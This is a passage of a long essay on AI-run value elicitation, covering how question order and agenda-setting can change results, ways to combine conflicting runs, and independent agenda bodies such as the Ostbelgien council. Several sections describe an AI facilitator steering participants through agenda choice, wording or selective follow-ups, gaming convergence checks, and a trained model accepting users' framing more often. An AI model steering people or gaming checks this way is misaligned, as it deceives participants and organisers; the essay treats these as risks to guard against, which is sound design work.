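An auditor can repeat the search for every option. If only the announced winner could have won, no agenda-setter could have changed the result by reordering the same votes. But an AI that wants to steer the result can use the same search to find the agenda it needs. Bredereck and colleagues also tried their methods on real voting data and found that an agenda-setter could rarely change the winner. This is encouraging, but it concerns only how a group combines its votes, not how the order affects the votes themselves.

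The auditor also has to know which procedure the group is using. Under the amendment procedure, a Condorcet winner wins from any place on the agenda. Under the successive procedure, Bredereck and colleagues point out, it is certain to win only from one of the last two places. In one of their examples, three voters have these rankings:

- Voter 1: a, b, c
- Voter 2: b, a, c
- Voter 3: c, a, b

Option a beats each of the others by two votes to one. But if a comes first, the group rejects it, because only voter 1 prefers it to both of the others, and then chooses b over c. If a comes second or third, it wins. No option before a can pass, because a majority would have to prefer that option to everything still to come, including a.

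The problem is harder when people have ranked only some of the options, as they often will partway through an elicitation. An auditor might then ask whether an option could win under at least one way of filling in the missing preferences. Bredereck and colleagues prove that this question is NP-complete for both procedures, which means that nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works in every case. Checking whether an option wins however the gaps are filled is also hard under the amendment procedure, but easy under the successive procedure. These results matter mainly for long lists, because all of these questions remain manageable when there are few options.

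Checking whether an option wins under every order can be easier than checking whether it wins under one. *Dealing with Incomplete Agents' Preferences and an Uncertain Agenda* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2008) studies votes between pairs of options, including the amendment procedure, and allows some people's votes to count more than others'. It shows that a computer can quickly determine whether an option is sure to win under every agenda, whatever the missing preferences are. The computer only needs to check that the option beats each rival even if all the missing preferences go against it. For example, if 60 of 101 participants have already said they prefer A to B, the other 41 cannot stop A from beating B. It is much harder to determine whether an option could win under at least one agenda and one way of filling in the missing preferences.

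Switching to another voting rule may not prevent an AI from finding a favourable agenda. Yang (2023), in *On the Complexity of the Two-Stage Majoritarian Rule*, studied a newer procedure designed to avoid some flaws of the other two and found that this search takes polynomial time there as well.

All these algorithms take people's preferences as given, so they cannot detect whether the order of the questions affected the answers. To detect that, the organisers would still need to compare groups who answered in different orders.

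### When a model learns to agree

A developer could train an AI to give the same result in every order to help it pass convergence checks. An October 2026 experiment from Google DeepMind suggests why this might not help. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small language model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue well about moral dilemmas, hoping it would also judge them better.

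The study used 156 dilemmas from classic novels, and a logic program confirmed that each involved two duties that nobody could fulfil together. The model argued about each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and wrote eight answers for each. It then compared its own answers two at a time, in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie. Answers that did well in these comparisons earned a higher reward.

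De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the model on material that it had not trained on.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Picked the right moral for a fable from five choices | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a personal problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sided with whichever party was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
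| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |

The model became more decisive, and its verdicts depended less on the order of the options, but its judgement did not improve. It did slightly worse on the fables, the only one of these tests with clear right answers, and it accepted the user's assumptions more often. Rescoring the advice with a larger model also showed that acceptance of the user's framing had risen. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to rely on the most convenient premise, the one the user has just supplied.

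Putting four selected examples in the prompt, without any training, had an even stronger effect. Verdicts changed with the order only 2.1% of the time, but the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases. Not every measure got worse, since the model sided with the storyteller less often.

The improvement in consistency did not carry over to every task. When the trained model compared pairs of arguments written by people, its preference changed with their order 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training. A facilitator that passes a convergence check on one kind of question may therefore fail it on another.

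These results come from one small model, and the researchers trained each version only once. But the pattern was the same in two variants, one trained on synthetic dilemmas and the other with the reward also applied to the model's private reasoning. The experiment shows that consistency can rise without better judgement. The training did not directly reward consistent verdicts, so the experiment does not show what would happen if it did.

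Training a facilitator directly to reach the same result under different question orders would probably make the check less informative. Agreement between orders is useful evidence only if it is less likely for unsound results than for sound ones. Suppose half of a facilitator's results are sound, meaning that they reflect what the participants value. If sound results pass the check 95% of the time and unsound ones 20% of the time, a result that passes has an 83% chance of being sound. If training raises the pass rate for unsound results to 80% and leaves the rate for sound ones unchanged, that chance falls to 54%, only slightly above the 50% before the check.

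A facilitator trained to pass convergence checks could learn to steer every interview towards the same conclusion, perhaps through its wording or by giving participants' answers less weight. Developers should therefore use these checks only for testing, not for training. They can also test whether the result changes when it should, by giving the facilitator simulated participants whose values differ in known ways. If it reports the same conclusion for all of them, its agreement across orders is not evidence that it avoids steering.

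## What to conclude when different orders disagree

Organisers may run the same elicitation under several question orders and get different results. Accepting whatever most runs support can work for a single yes-or-no question, but it can fail when the answers constrain each other.

Taking the majority result for each statement separately can produce an inconsistent set of views. The person whose views about eating meat conflict gives up whichever of the principle, the fact and the permission comes last. Each statement comes last in two of the six orders, so the person keeps it in the other four. Accepting every statement that was kept in a majority of runs therefore brings back the inconsistent set the person started with, although none of the six runs ended with all three statements.

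When more statements are involved in a conflict, each one is accepted in a larger majority of orders, even though they can't all be true. If someone is inclined to accept five statements, of which any four can be true together but not all five, each statement is accepted in 80% of orders.

Counting whole results instead of single statements avoids the contradiction, but in the meat example it produces a three-way tie. The outcome also depends on which orders the organisers permit. For example, requiring the principle to come before the fact breaks the tie, and the winning conclusion is then that eating meat causes no avoidable suffering.

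A higher threshold is safer. Each run ends with consistent views, so it leaves out at least one of any n statements that conflict. The n statements therefore survive, on average, in at most this share of runs:

(n − 1)/n

They cannot all exceed their own average. A threshold above two-thirds therefore rules out conflicts among three statements, and one of 95% rules out conflicts among up to 19. But the organisers may then learn very little. In the meat example, no statement passes the threshold, and no statement's negation does either.

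### What the alternatives cost

| Response | Result in the meat example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only what every order yields | None of the three statements | One unusual run can remove a finding |
| Report the whole range | Three sets of views, each giving up one statement | Somebody else still has to choose |
| Pick one run by lot | One of those three sets, with equal chances | Another draw might give a different answer |
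| Show the person the conflict and ask again | Whatever the person then gives up | The answer may depend on the explanation |
| Leave the matter open | No conclusion | Existing practice continues by default |

How much the results of different orders have in common depends on the kind of question. *The Condorcet set* (Nehring, Pivato and Puppe, 2014) studies the same step-by-step majority voting as List. Some order leads to a given set of views exactly when that set is consistent and no other consistent set agrees with the majority on all the same issues plus at least one more. In the worst case, called global indeterminacy, each issue gets a "yes" under some order and a "no" under another, so no answer is common to all orders. This can happen when a group ranks options or sorts them into categories, where even a slight inconsistency in the majority's views can be enough.

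Dividing a budget is much less troublesome. Suppose three participants have 10 million to share out.

| | Health | Education | Defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Second participant | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Third participant | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Most that a majority supports | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

The amounts the majority wants add up to 1 million more than the budget, and the order of the votes determines which item loses that million. But every order gives at least 3 million each to health and education and at least 2 million to defence, so the organisers can report 8 of the 10 million as settled.

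If the organisers keep only the conclusions that every order produces, anyone who prefers the default can also block a conclusion by finding one order that leads to a different answer. For example, a facilitator that wants no finding about privacy can search for such an order by simulating the participants. The organisers can limit this by using randomly drawn orders and accepting any conclusion that at least 95% of the runs support.

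Reporting the whole range of results is transparent, but it lets readers choose among them. The AI's developer could pick the result it likes best and truthfully say that the elicitation supports it. The organisers can narrow the range first by removing any result that overrules a unanimous view. In List's example of a government budget, this removes the tax rise that all three members oppose and leaves three results, each of which drops one spending increase. At least one result always remains, because the group could have settled its unanimous points first, and these cannot conflict when every member accepts all of them. But the organisers learn which points are unanimous only after hearing the answers. Nehring and colleagues found in 2013 that an order fixed in advance can guarantee respect for unanimous views when a group ranks options or sorts them into categories, but that no such order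 exists for many other tasks.

Counting how many people each result overrules can also narrow the range. Suppose 100 people vote on the statements about meat, and 40 share Kim's views, 35 share Lee's and 25 share Sam's.

| Statement given up | People overruled on the principle | On the fact | On the permission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | 25 | 35 | 60 | 120 |
| Fact | 25 | 65 | 40 | 130 |
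| Principle | 75 | 35 | 40 | 150 |

The median rule picks the consistent set of views with the lowest total distance, so here the group gives up the permission, which had the smallest majority. Nehring and colleagues compare a family of rules based on such distances. They show that, under a mild condition, the median rule is the only one in the family that always follows the majority when the majority's views are consistent. The rule does not use the order of the questions, but its result depends on how the organisers split the issue into statements. If only Kim, Lee and Sam vote, the result is a tie.

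One person's runs don't provide votes of this kind. List mentions that his model could be extended from plain acceptance to degrees of belief. This suggests asking how confident the person is in each statement and giving up the least certain. Those ratings could also depend on the order of the questions, so the organisers would have to test them for order effects.

Drawing lots always produces an answer. Arbital recommends something similar for a host who can bring only one kind of juice to two guests with different tastes. If no juice pleases both, the host should look for a juice that one guest likes and the other doesn't mind, and flip a coin to decide who gets their way. This seems right when something has to be done and nobody loses much, but it is harder to accept for a lasting decision about which moral principle an AI should follow.

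The facilitator can give the person a say in resolving the conflict by showing all three statements together and asking which one they would give up. Arbital similarly suggests that the customer with circular preferences about pizza could choose from all three toppings at once instead of in pairs. The facilitator still has to list the statements in some order and explain why they conflict. Either could influence the answer, so the organisers should vary both. This may achieve nothing for a group, because Kim, Lee and Sam each hold consistent views already, and learning that the group's majorities conflict gives none of them a reason to change their mind.

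Leaving the matter open, as Arbital advises for pizza toppings, lets people go on choosing for themselves. According to the entry, though, the method would be suspect if an AI found no coherent wish on any subject. Leaving the matter open is less neutral for meat. If the organisers report no conclusion, people will presumably go on eating it, so the practical result is the same as if they had concluded that eating meat is permitted. Meat-eaters and producers gain from this default, and animals cannot object to it.

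### The argument that order should make no difference

Choosing among these responses is easier with a view about how much weight an order-dependent result deserves. A simple argument says that it deserves none:

1. The order in which someone considers questions is not evidence about what is valuable.
2. A result that varies with the order therefore reflects something other than the person's values.
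3. A result that reflects something other than the person's values should carry no authority.

Some orders give people a better understanding of the question than others do, which is an objection to the claim about evidence. People who learn what a medical trial involves before saying whether they would join give better-informed answers than people who learn it afterwards. An order can also express a judgement about what matters most. List points out that the sequence in his model can rank statements by how basic or weighty they are, rather than by time, and earlier statements then overrule later ones because they weigh more. If someone is surer that causing avoidable suffering is wrong than that eating meat is acceptable, they have a reason to put the principle about suffering first.

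But in these cases the information or the confidence is what matters, and the organisers can deal with either directly, by giving everyone the same information at the start and asking people how sure they are. The claim still seems right for orders that inform people equally well and that nobody has a reason to rank. A facilitator that says its order teaches better should have to show this, for example through higher scores on a factual test afterwards. Even then, the order of the principle and the permission would matter in the meat example.

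The step from evidence to values is weaker because it assumes that the person had a definite value before the interview, which a good order would reveal and a bad one would distort. The philosopher David Enoch (2005), in a passage quoted under the writer Gwern's post *Against utilitarianism*, compares two ways of thinking about a watch. Normally we check the battery because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could not be wrong, and a fresh battery would not make it more accurate. Similarly, if answers track a value that exists independently of them, disagreement between orders is measurement error, and combining many runs may help. But if the answers partly create the value, there may be no error to remove.

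The path a person takes can also shape their values without making those values worse. Someone who tends a garden for years may come to love it, though they would not have cared about gardens if they had taken up chess instead. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while you are leading it, not on how you would have felt if you had never led it. On this view, the gardener's life is no less good for them because they would have been indifferent to it as a chess player.

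This defence is more convincing for values formed over a life than for values formed in an interview. When an AI extrapolates someone's values, it also follows paths that the person has never taken. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) imagines that a fully informed version of someone converts to a religion, which the information permits but does not require. The convert then wants the actual person to convert too, but Shemmer argues that it would be unreasonable for the actual person to do so, even if they knew of this wish. So a value that depends on a path may have authority for someone who took that path without binding someone for whom an AI only simulated it. And if a facilitator chose a real person's path in order to produce a value, the facilitator steered that person, even if their attachment to the value is sincere.

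The claim about authority also goes too far. In every run of the meat example, the person gives up exactly one statement, so all the runs show that the person's views need changing and that one change is enough. A result that depends on the order can therefore have more authority than one that no order produces, though no more than the results of equally good orders. That is enough reason to stop an agenda-setter from choosing among these results, but not to discard them all.

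### Ideal advisers who disagree

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem for decades. According to one family of theories, something is good for you if a fully informed and rational version of you would advise you to pursue it. In 1994, David Sobel argued that such an adviser may be unable to compare your possible lives. As *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* presents it, his argument assumes that some lives can be judged only from experience and that living one life can prevent you from experiencing another without bias.

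If the adviser experiences the lives one after another and remembers them all, the order matters. Someone who has been rich experiences poverty differently from someone who has only ever been poor. Sobel therefore considers an amnesia model, in which the adviser forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. This is like interviewing someone repeatedly when they remember none of the earlier interviews. But Sobel objects that remembering a life among many others may be very different from living it, so the adviser may still misjudge it, and that the process might even drive the adviser insane. He also argues that a person's outlook changes over time, so there will be many ideal advisers, who may disagree.

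Gwern replies that the argument requires an adviser who never makes mistakes. No way of making moral judgements could meet that standard, so the argument would count against all of them. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* similarly argues that a theory defining what is good for you has to get every case right, but coherent extrapolated volition only has to be accurate enough, because it is meant as a way for an AI to find out what is good for you. This is a good reply to the worry about imperfect memory. It is a weaker reply to the worry about disagreement between advisers, because "accurate enough" has a clear meaning only if there is a right answer to be close to. One commenter on Gwern's post suggests that when well-informed advisers disagree about which of two lives to recommend, the lives may simply be incomparable. In that case, it would be accurate to report both.

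In a comment on the same article about ideal advisers, Yudkowsky questions whether living a life always makes someone a better judge of it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, but he does not want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him heroin. Similarly, the answer someone gives after the longest or most intense sequence of questions is not necessarily the best informed.

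The article's own solution is a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates versions of the person who have developed along different paths, and some of them vote and make trades, so no single adviser has to live every life. But if three members had each given up a different statement about meat, they would be in the position of Kim, Lee and Sam, and majority votes on single statements would again accept all three statements. The article also warns that if most paths drive the person mad, most of the members could be mad if they are selected at random.

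Trading could break the deadlock, but it makes the default very important. Arbital describes a problem that Thomas Cederborg found in a version where, if negotiations fail, one member drawn by lot becomes dictator. Suppose that 1% of the members want an outcome worth −100 to everyone else, while the best possible outcome is worth 1. Even if every other dictator would bring about that best outcome, the rest can expect only this from the lottery:

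0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

They would be better off accepting any deal worth zero to them, so the 1% can demand almost everything. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out the lottery as a default.

Connie Rosati raised a deeper doubt in 1995. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) explains that some choices, unlike a choice between ice cream flavors, change the person who makes them. Someone choosing between a life of sympathy for others and one of determined insensitivity is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. Rosati argues that an adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that no independent personality would remain to prefer either. She also argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and that people may not care what such a different adviser wants for them.

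Norlin answers that Rosati raises difficulties but doesn't prove that such an adviser is impossible. He adds that her objections apply to full information, and that she might accept an account based on what the person is capable of knowing. For elicitation, this favours modest extrapolation, which stays close to what participants can understand and recognise as their own view. Fewer paths would probably disagree, but some disagreement would remain, since the conflict about meat can arise without superhuman knowledge.

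### When there may be no answer to find

Yudkowsky anticipated some of this in the 2004 essay that introduced coherent extrapolated volition. He used "spread" for uncertainty about where extrapolation would lead, as when someone might or might not want a banana tomorrow, and "muddle" for self-contradiction, as when someone would reject the banana if they got it and complain if they didn't. The meat example has both, because the muddle in the person's starting views produces a spread of results. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly, with little spread or muddle. But to measure spread, someone has to decide which orders to count and how much weight to give each. For example, requiring the principle to come before the fact rules out one of the three results, which reduces the spread without making the person more certain of anything.

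Stuart Armstrong, who led the 2020 work on riggable learning, argues more radically that many people in the Cold War survey about reporters had no true opinion for either order to reveal. Their values were underdetermined, with some attachment to press freedom and some to national loyalty, and the first question brought out one more than the other. There are several reasonable ways to settle such values, and choosing among them is itself a value judgement. For example, he asks whether people's behaviour when drunk shows what they really value. He would settle this by asking them whether they want it to, and they will probably be sober when they answer.

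Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar view in a 2021 essay on idealised values. He argues that there are many ways to idealise a person, and perhaps no fact about which is right. People can treat their possible idealised selves as advisers, but at some point they may have to decide for themselves what to stand for.

The best reply to Armstrong is that a value judgement need not be arbitrary or partisan. Underdetermined values still rule out many answers, and people who disagree about an answer can often agree on how to reach one. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, but both could accept one that works out the mass from the evidence. The reply to Carlsmith is that participants need to choose only where their idealised selves diverge, and that this choice can itself be steered, because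 a participant deciding between three results will see them in some order, with somebody's description of each.

Arbital notes that the scientists will find it easier to agree before the AI has produced an answer. They will also find it easier to agree on a rule for handling disagreement between orders before the first run, when nobody knows whether drawing lots, a 95% threshold or an open verdict will favour their side. After the results are known, anyone who can predict the outcome of each rule can choose the one that gives the conclusion they want.

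## Giving an independent party control of the agenda

Even when organisers fix the order of questions or draw it by lot, somebody must still write the questions and list the permitted orders. If the AI or a company with a stake in the result does this, it keeps much of its power to steer the result. The organisers can instead have an independent body set the agenda and the AI only ask the questions, with neither able to change the other's part.

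In a strict version, the agenda body settles the questions, their wording and their order before the interviews begin, and the AI may not add, drop, reword or reorder questions. The agenda body sees no answers until all the interviews are over, because it could otherwise use them to adapt the agenda, as a facilitator trying to steer participants would. The AI may learn to predict the participants, but it can't use those predictions to choose the order of questions. The agenda body, which does choose the order, knows less about the participants.

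Giving an independent party control of the agenda doesn't stop the order of questions from affecting the result, since the person in the meat example gives up the last statement no matter who wrote the list. It moves influence over the order from the AI to the new agenda-setter, so the protection against steering depends on whether that party has a stake in the result and is independent of the AI.

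In recent AI-assisted deliberations, researchers have usually set the questions. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024, uses group members' written opinions to draft statements the group might agree on, but the research team supplied the questions. *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* (Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt) describes an experiment in which over 4,000 Americans each discussed a topic with one of six AI models. The topics came from earlier deliberative polls, in which random samples of citizens discuss fixed proposals and answer a survey before and after. Choosing the topic in advance stops the AI from changing the subject of the study, but an AI that talks freely can still determine which aspect comes up first.

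### A body chosen by lot

People chosen at random have no career to protect and are unlikely to share one interest in the result. In ancient Athens, a council of 500 citizens chosen by lot set the agenda for the People's Assembly but could not pass laws. Bouricius (2013), in *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition*, builds on this in a proposal for a modern legislature. (Sortition means selection by lot.)

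| Body | Task | Limit on its power |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda Council | Chooses the topics | Cannot draft or vote on bills |
| Interest Panels, about 12 volunteers each | Draft proposals | Cannot adopt them |
| Review Panel, perhaps 150 people | Holds hearings and turns the drafts into a bill | Cannot start or pass a bill |
| Policy Jury, at least 400 people | Hears both sides and votes in secret | Cannot debate the bill |
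| Rules Council | Sets procedures for the other bodies | Does not know which future bills they will help |
| Oversight Council | Judges whether staff are fair | Does not deal with policy |

Everyone except the Interest Panels' volunteers is chosen by lot. Citizens can also force a topic onto the agenda by petition. The Rules Council decides how many signatures they need, because the Agenda Council might set the number too high to protect its own power. An elicitation could use the same arrangement to let participants add a question that the agenda body left out.

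Bouricius also worries that if the same staff present the arguments on both sides, they might steer the jury towards their own interests. The Oversight Council therefore hears complaints and should probably be able to dismiss staff. An AI facilitator would be in much the same position, so somebody other than the agenda body should be able to replace it.

Nobody has implemented the whole scheme or tested whether its bodies would check each other as intended, but a small region of Belgium has tried something similar.

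### The citizens' council in Belgium

In 2019, the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking Community, also called Ostbelgien, set up a permanent Citizens' Council to choose topics for temporary citizens' assemblies. The council has 24 members, drawn by lot from people who have already served in an assembly. They serve for 18 months, and a third of them are replaced every six months. The council needs a two-thirds majority to set an assembly's question. The assembly, which has 25 to 50 members, then makes recommendations to parliament.

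For *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?*, Junius (2025) interviewed 17 people involved. One of the designers said they deliberately gave the council control of the agenda because the stage before citizens deliberate is especially open to manipulation. In practice, council members often followed the permanent secretariat, a small team of parliamentary staff. The secretariat drew up a list of experts for the council to approve, and the council had adopted the secretariat's version every time. One member pointed out that the council met only once a month for a small payment, and that members would find it very hard to tell if the secretariat manipulated the selection.

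Even descriptions of the formal rules differ. According to Junius, the council appoints the experts and the facilitator, but Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) says the permanent secretary appoints them. Under the original plan in newDemocracy's *Eupen Model* (2019), a single full-time employee already drew the lots and prepared the assemblies' information.

None of this shows that anyone abused their position. According to the study's *Appendix 1*, no interviewee described deliberate capture, in which a powerful group takes control of the process for its own ends. The secretariat's list may have passed every time because it was good. But most interviewees had never thought about capture before, so their not noticing any is weak evidence that there was none. The checks did work in one case. After participants and academic observers complained that a facilitator was steering too much,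 the organisers heard all sides and the facilitator was replaced. People in the room could see how the facilitator behaved, but they would find it much harder to notice that an inconvenient expert had been left off a list.

The council has also lost some of its formal control. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least one topic must now come from the parliament's Bureau, where the political groups set parliament's own agenda. Parliament reasonably wanted advice on matters it was about to decide, but the institution that pays for the process and receives its results is now guaranteed a topic. An AI developer that funded an elicitation might ask for the same guarantee.

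The council can control the agenda without controlling what happens afterwards. In *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies*, Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues compared the first two assemblies' recommendations with the official response. Politicians fully supported 2 of the 13 on care and 6 of the 31 on inclusive education. They accepted others only after changing them, sometimes so much that the original purpose was lost. The pandemic had disrupted both assemblies, and some proposals already existed or lay outside the region's powers. A developer could likewise leave the agenda entirely to citizens and then choose which of their findings to use.

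### The French climate convention

In France, the organisers did more to shape the discussion. The Citizens' Convention for Climate, launched in 2019, asked 150 randomly chosen people to propose measures against climate change. Berghmans (2024) explains that the convention divided them into five working groups, on production, consumption, housing, transport and food, so energy had no dedicated discussion, although it matters to all five topics. Experts joined late and rather hastily, and the citizens eventually relied on them to produce the measures.

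The people setting the agenda and the people running the sessions also worked together. In Missions Publiques' *Two insider views into the French Citizens’ Convention on Climate*, the organisers recall that the governance committee met for three hours every week and invited the facilitators to help design each session. This probably made the sessions run better, but it meant neither group was an independent check on the other.

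Researchers who observed the convention disagree about how much this mattered. Some found that the governance committee had strongly framed the discussion but that the citizens kept their freedom of choice. Others saw a high risk of experts dominating the legal and governance work but concluded that the citizens had resisted capture. Both views could be right, since people can choose freely among the measures in front of them while somebody else decides which subjects they discuss. With only one convention, nobody can tell what the same 150 people would have proposed if energy had been a sixth theme.

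### Letting participants choose

The participants seem the obvious people to set the agenda, since the values are theirs. In a one-to-one interview, each person could pick the next topic. If the order then affected the conclusion, it would at least be an order the person chose.

Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026), in *Why This and Not That?*, studied what people do with this choice. They recruited 62 people facing a big life decision and had each talk it over with an AI agent. The agent sorted their thoughts into three topics: feelings and values; practical constraints and other people's opinions; and past experience. For each topic, it added the number of separate thoughts to the number of times the person had expanded on one. Normally it would then have moved the conversation, without asking, to the topic with the lowest total.

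In the study, the agent paused at these moments instead. It described the imbalance, asked the person why they thought it had arisen, and let them choose what to explore next. Across 232 such moments, people picked the agent's preferred topic 105 times (45.3%).

The 45.3% figure measures how often people's choices happened to match the agent's preference. It does not measure deference, because the agent never revealed that preference. If all three topics and the option to stop were available every time, someone choosing at random would have matched the agent 25% of the time. So the agent's rule partly matched what people wanted, but an agent acting on its own would have chosen a different next step in more than half the cases.

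The agent also lacked the information to do much better. In one set of 19 moments that looked alike to it, people's explanations for the imbalance fell into eight categories, from enjoying talking about their feelings to having no idea. Someone who has deliberately focused on what matters most needs a different next question from someone who is avoiding a painful subject.

The AI still had some influence on these choices. When people continued the conversation, they left the dominant topic 74.4% of the time, but the agent had first told them which topic was dominant. Tarvirdians and colleagues had no comparison group that chose without hearing this, so they couldn't measure how much the description affected the choice. A facilitator could steer people away from a topic by describing it as already well covered. If participants are to choose the topics themselves, someone other than the facilitator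 should write the list of topics and any description of progress so far.

Suppose Kim, Lee and Sam, whose preferences form a majority cycle, vote on which agenda to use. If they know that the option introduced last will win, they will rank the agendas just as they rank the options. The majority's preferences among agendas will then form the same cycle, so somebody still has to decide the order in which they vote on the agendas.

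### Taking turns and the advantage of going last

*The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making* (Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, 2006) shows that rotating control of the agenda can give nearly all the power to whoever proposes last, even though rotation seems fair because nobody controls the whole agenda.

Suppose five participants each want an AI to follow a special rule. Each rule gives 6 points to the person who wants it and takes about 1 point from everyone, including that person. These losses differ slightly, so nobody is ever indifferent. The participants take turns proposing a package of rules, which replaces the standing package if a majority votes for it. Everyone knows that Eve will propose last.

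| Final package | Eve | Each other person whose rule is included | Each person whose rule is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0 | – | 0 |
| All five rules | 1 | 1 | – |
| Eve's rule and two others | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Eve's rule alone | 5 | – | −1 |

In the last round, Eve needs two votes besides her own. Whatever package is standing, she can find one that includes her rule and wins a majority. She never has to include more than two other people's rules to do this, so at least two participants will be left out.

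Participants who expect to be left out would rather bear the burden of one rule than of two or three, and so would Eve if that one rule is hers. Together they have a majority, so in an earlier round they can pass Eve's rule alone, and Eve will keep it when her turn comes. The same reasoning eliminates every other package she might have ended up with. The group therefore ends up with Eve's rule alone, whatever package it started with, as long as at least four of the five participants get a turn or Eve gets more than one turn. This leaves each of the other four worse off than if the group had never met.

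Giving more people a turn makes this worse. If Eve had been the only proposer, in a single round that started with no rules, she would have had to include two other rules to win a majority.

Drawing the order by lot gives everyone the same chance of going last but does not reduce the power of the person who does. Bernheim and colleagues' 2004 version of the paper shows that, with 25 people, nearly equal costs and only three turns, the last proposer gets exactly what they want at least about 98% of the time. This assumes that the group knows the order in advance and nobody proposes twice in a row. The last proposer may lose this power if each proposer's name stays secret until their turn and the process ends without warning, but in large groups even a little notice restores most of it.

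These results depend on people's preferences. If a majority of the members get a turn to propose, a Condorcet winner still wins, whoever goes last. The results also assume that people look ahead, which protected voters from a fixed agenda but here helps the last proposer. If people judged each package only against the standing one, Eve would often have to include other people's rules to get her own.

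Rival agenda-setters could avoid the problem by working separately instead of taking turns. Two rivals with opposing interests would each write a complete agenda from the same set of questions, and the organisers would use each agenda with a different random group of participants. If both groups reach the same result, this is better evidence that the result does not depend on the order than agreement between two randomly drawn orders would be, because each rival was looking for an order that would change the result. If the results differ, the organisers learn roughly how far a motivated agenda-setter can shift the result, but they still need a rule for choosing between the two results.

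### A second AI

A second AI system could write agendas quickly and cheaply, and could spot a loaded question that a panel of citizens might miss. However, it may be able to predict the participants' answers as well as the facilitator can. The organisers would have to keep the participants' data from it, or it would have the same power to steer them as the facilitator.

A second AI may also have the same biases as the first. Kroner Dale and colleagues describe an experiment whose six models influenced people's views in quite similar ways. They find this encouraging, partly because the changes tended to go in the same direction as those in deliberative polls. But it is also a reason for caution about using one AI to check another, because models that learned from much of the same text may put the same questions first or treat the same values as needing no defence. The experiment did not test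 this, since it measured changes of opinion rather than choices of agenda. The models may have had similar effects simply because they gave people the same accurate information.

Shared biases matter most when one AI approves the other's work. Suppose the first AI writes a slanted agenda 10% of the time. If the second catches nine in ten of these, only 1% of all agendas are slanted and get through. If the two share most of their biases and the second catches only two in ten, the figure is 8%. Using models from different developers should help, but the organisers ought to measure how much, for example by mixing deliberately slanted agendas with ordinary ones and counting how many the second AI catches.

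### When independence is only formal

An agenda body can be formally independent of the AI and still depend on it for information. Members who know little about a subject will want a briefing and a list of possible questions, and the AI will usually be the quickest source of both. If the AI suggests 20 questions and the members remove five, the AI has still chosen the other 15. The Belgian council's experience with lists of experts suggests that busy members may not remove any.

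The organisers can reduce this dependence by getting suggestions from several sources and hiding which came from the AI. An open call for questions would also help. The Belgian council once required 100 signatures before it would consider a topic from the public, but few proposals reached that number. Now anyone's suggestion is eligible.

Expertise is harder to supply. The council members Junius interviewed found it difficult to make important decisions in an unfamiliar setting, so they turned to the staff. Longer terms would give members time to learn, but Bouricius points out that short terms make a body harder to corrupt. Requiring members to have served before, as the Belgian council does, is a sensible compromise, but it favours people who enjoyed taking part the first time, and they may not be typical.

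Choosing members by lot does not rule out capture either. They never face re-election, so voters cannot punish them for serving a private interest, and the public may pay little attention to their work. Junius found that the Belgian process received little media coverage after initial interest faded. But a body with many equal members is harder to capture than one with a powerful chair. The secretariat also answers to both parliament and the council, which gives a second institution a reason to notice problems. For an AI elicitation, this suggests that the developer should not be the only one able to appoint, pay or dismiss the people who set the agenda.

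### What delegation costs

A separate agenda body needs members, staff, briefings and time. The Belgian parliament planned one to three assemblies a year but reduced this to about one, because following up several sets of recommendations at once was too much work for the staff and the council. An AI could interview thousands of people while such a council waited for its next monthly meeting. This delay may be acceptable for principles that will guide an AI for years, but not for routine questions about what users prefer.

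The larger loss is probably the AI's ability to ask follow-up questions freely. If a council that met monthly had to approve each one, an interview with eight follow-ups would take eight months. The agenda body could instead approve a branching plan in advance, though no plan can cover every surprising answer. Such a plan is much safer when its author has no stake in the result.

For follow-up questions, the agenda body could allow a few fixed prompts, such as "Can you say more about that?" The AI could still steer participants by using these prompts selectively to make them reconsider certain answers, so it should use them after every answer or at random moments. When a participant raises something the plan does not cover, the AI can note it for the agenda body to consider in a later round. The participant may then wait weeks for a question that a good human interviewer would have asked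 immediately.

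## Publishing the rule that splits a question into parts

Whoever sets the agenda has to break large subjects into questions that people can answer. "What should an AI tutor do when a pupil cheats?" might become one question about harm, one about the tutor's duties and one about warning the pupil first. The way someone splits a question can reverse the result even if participants answer all the parts at once, so neither fixing nor randomising their order prevents this kind of steering. The organisers can instead publish a decomposition rule, which states how to split a large question and how to combine the answers.

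### How a split can reverse a result

*Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) describes a central bank board that settles disagreements by majority vote. The chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that most members think they won't. So the chair replaces that question on the agenda with two others, whether GDP will grow and whether growth implies rising prices.

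| | GDP will grow | Growth implies rising prices | Prices will rise |
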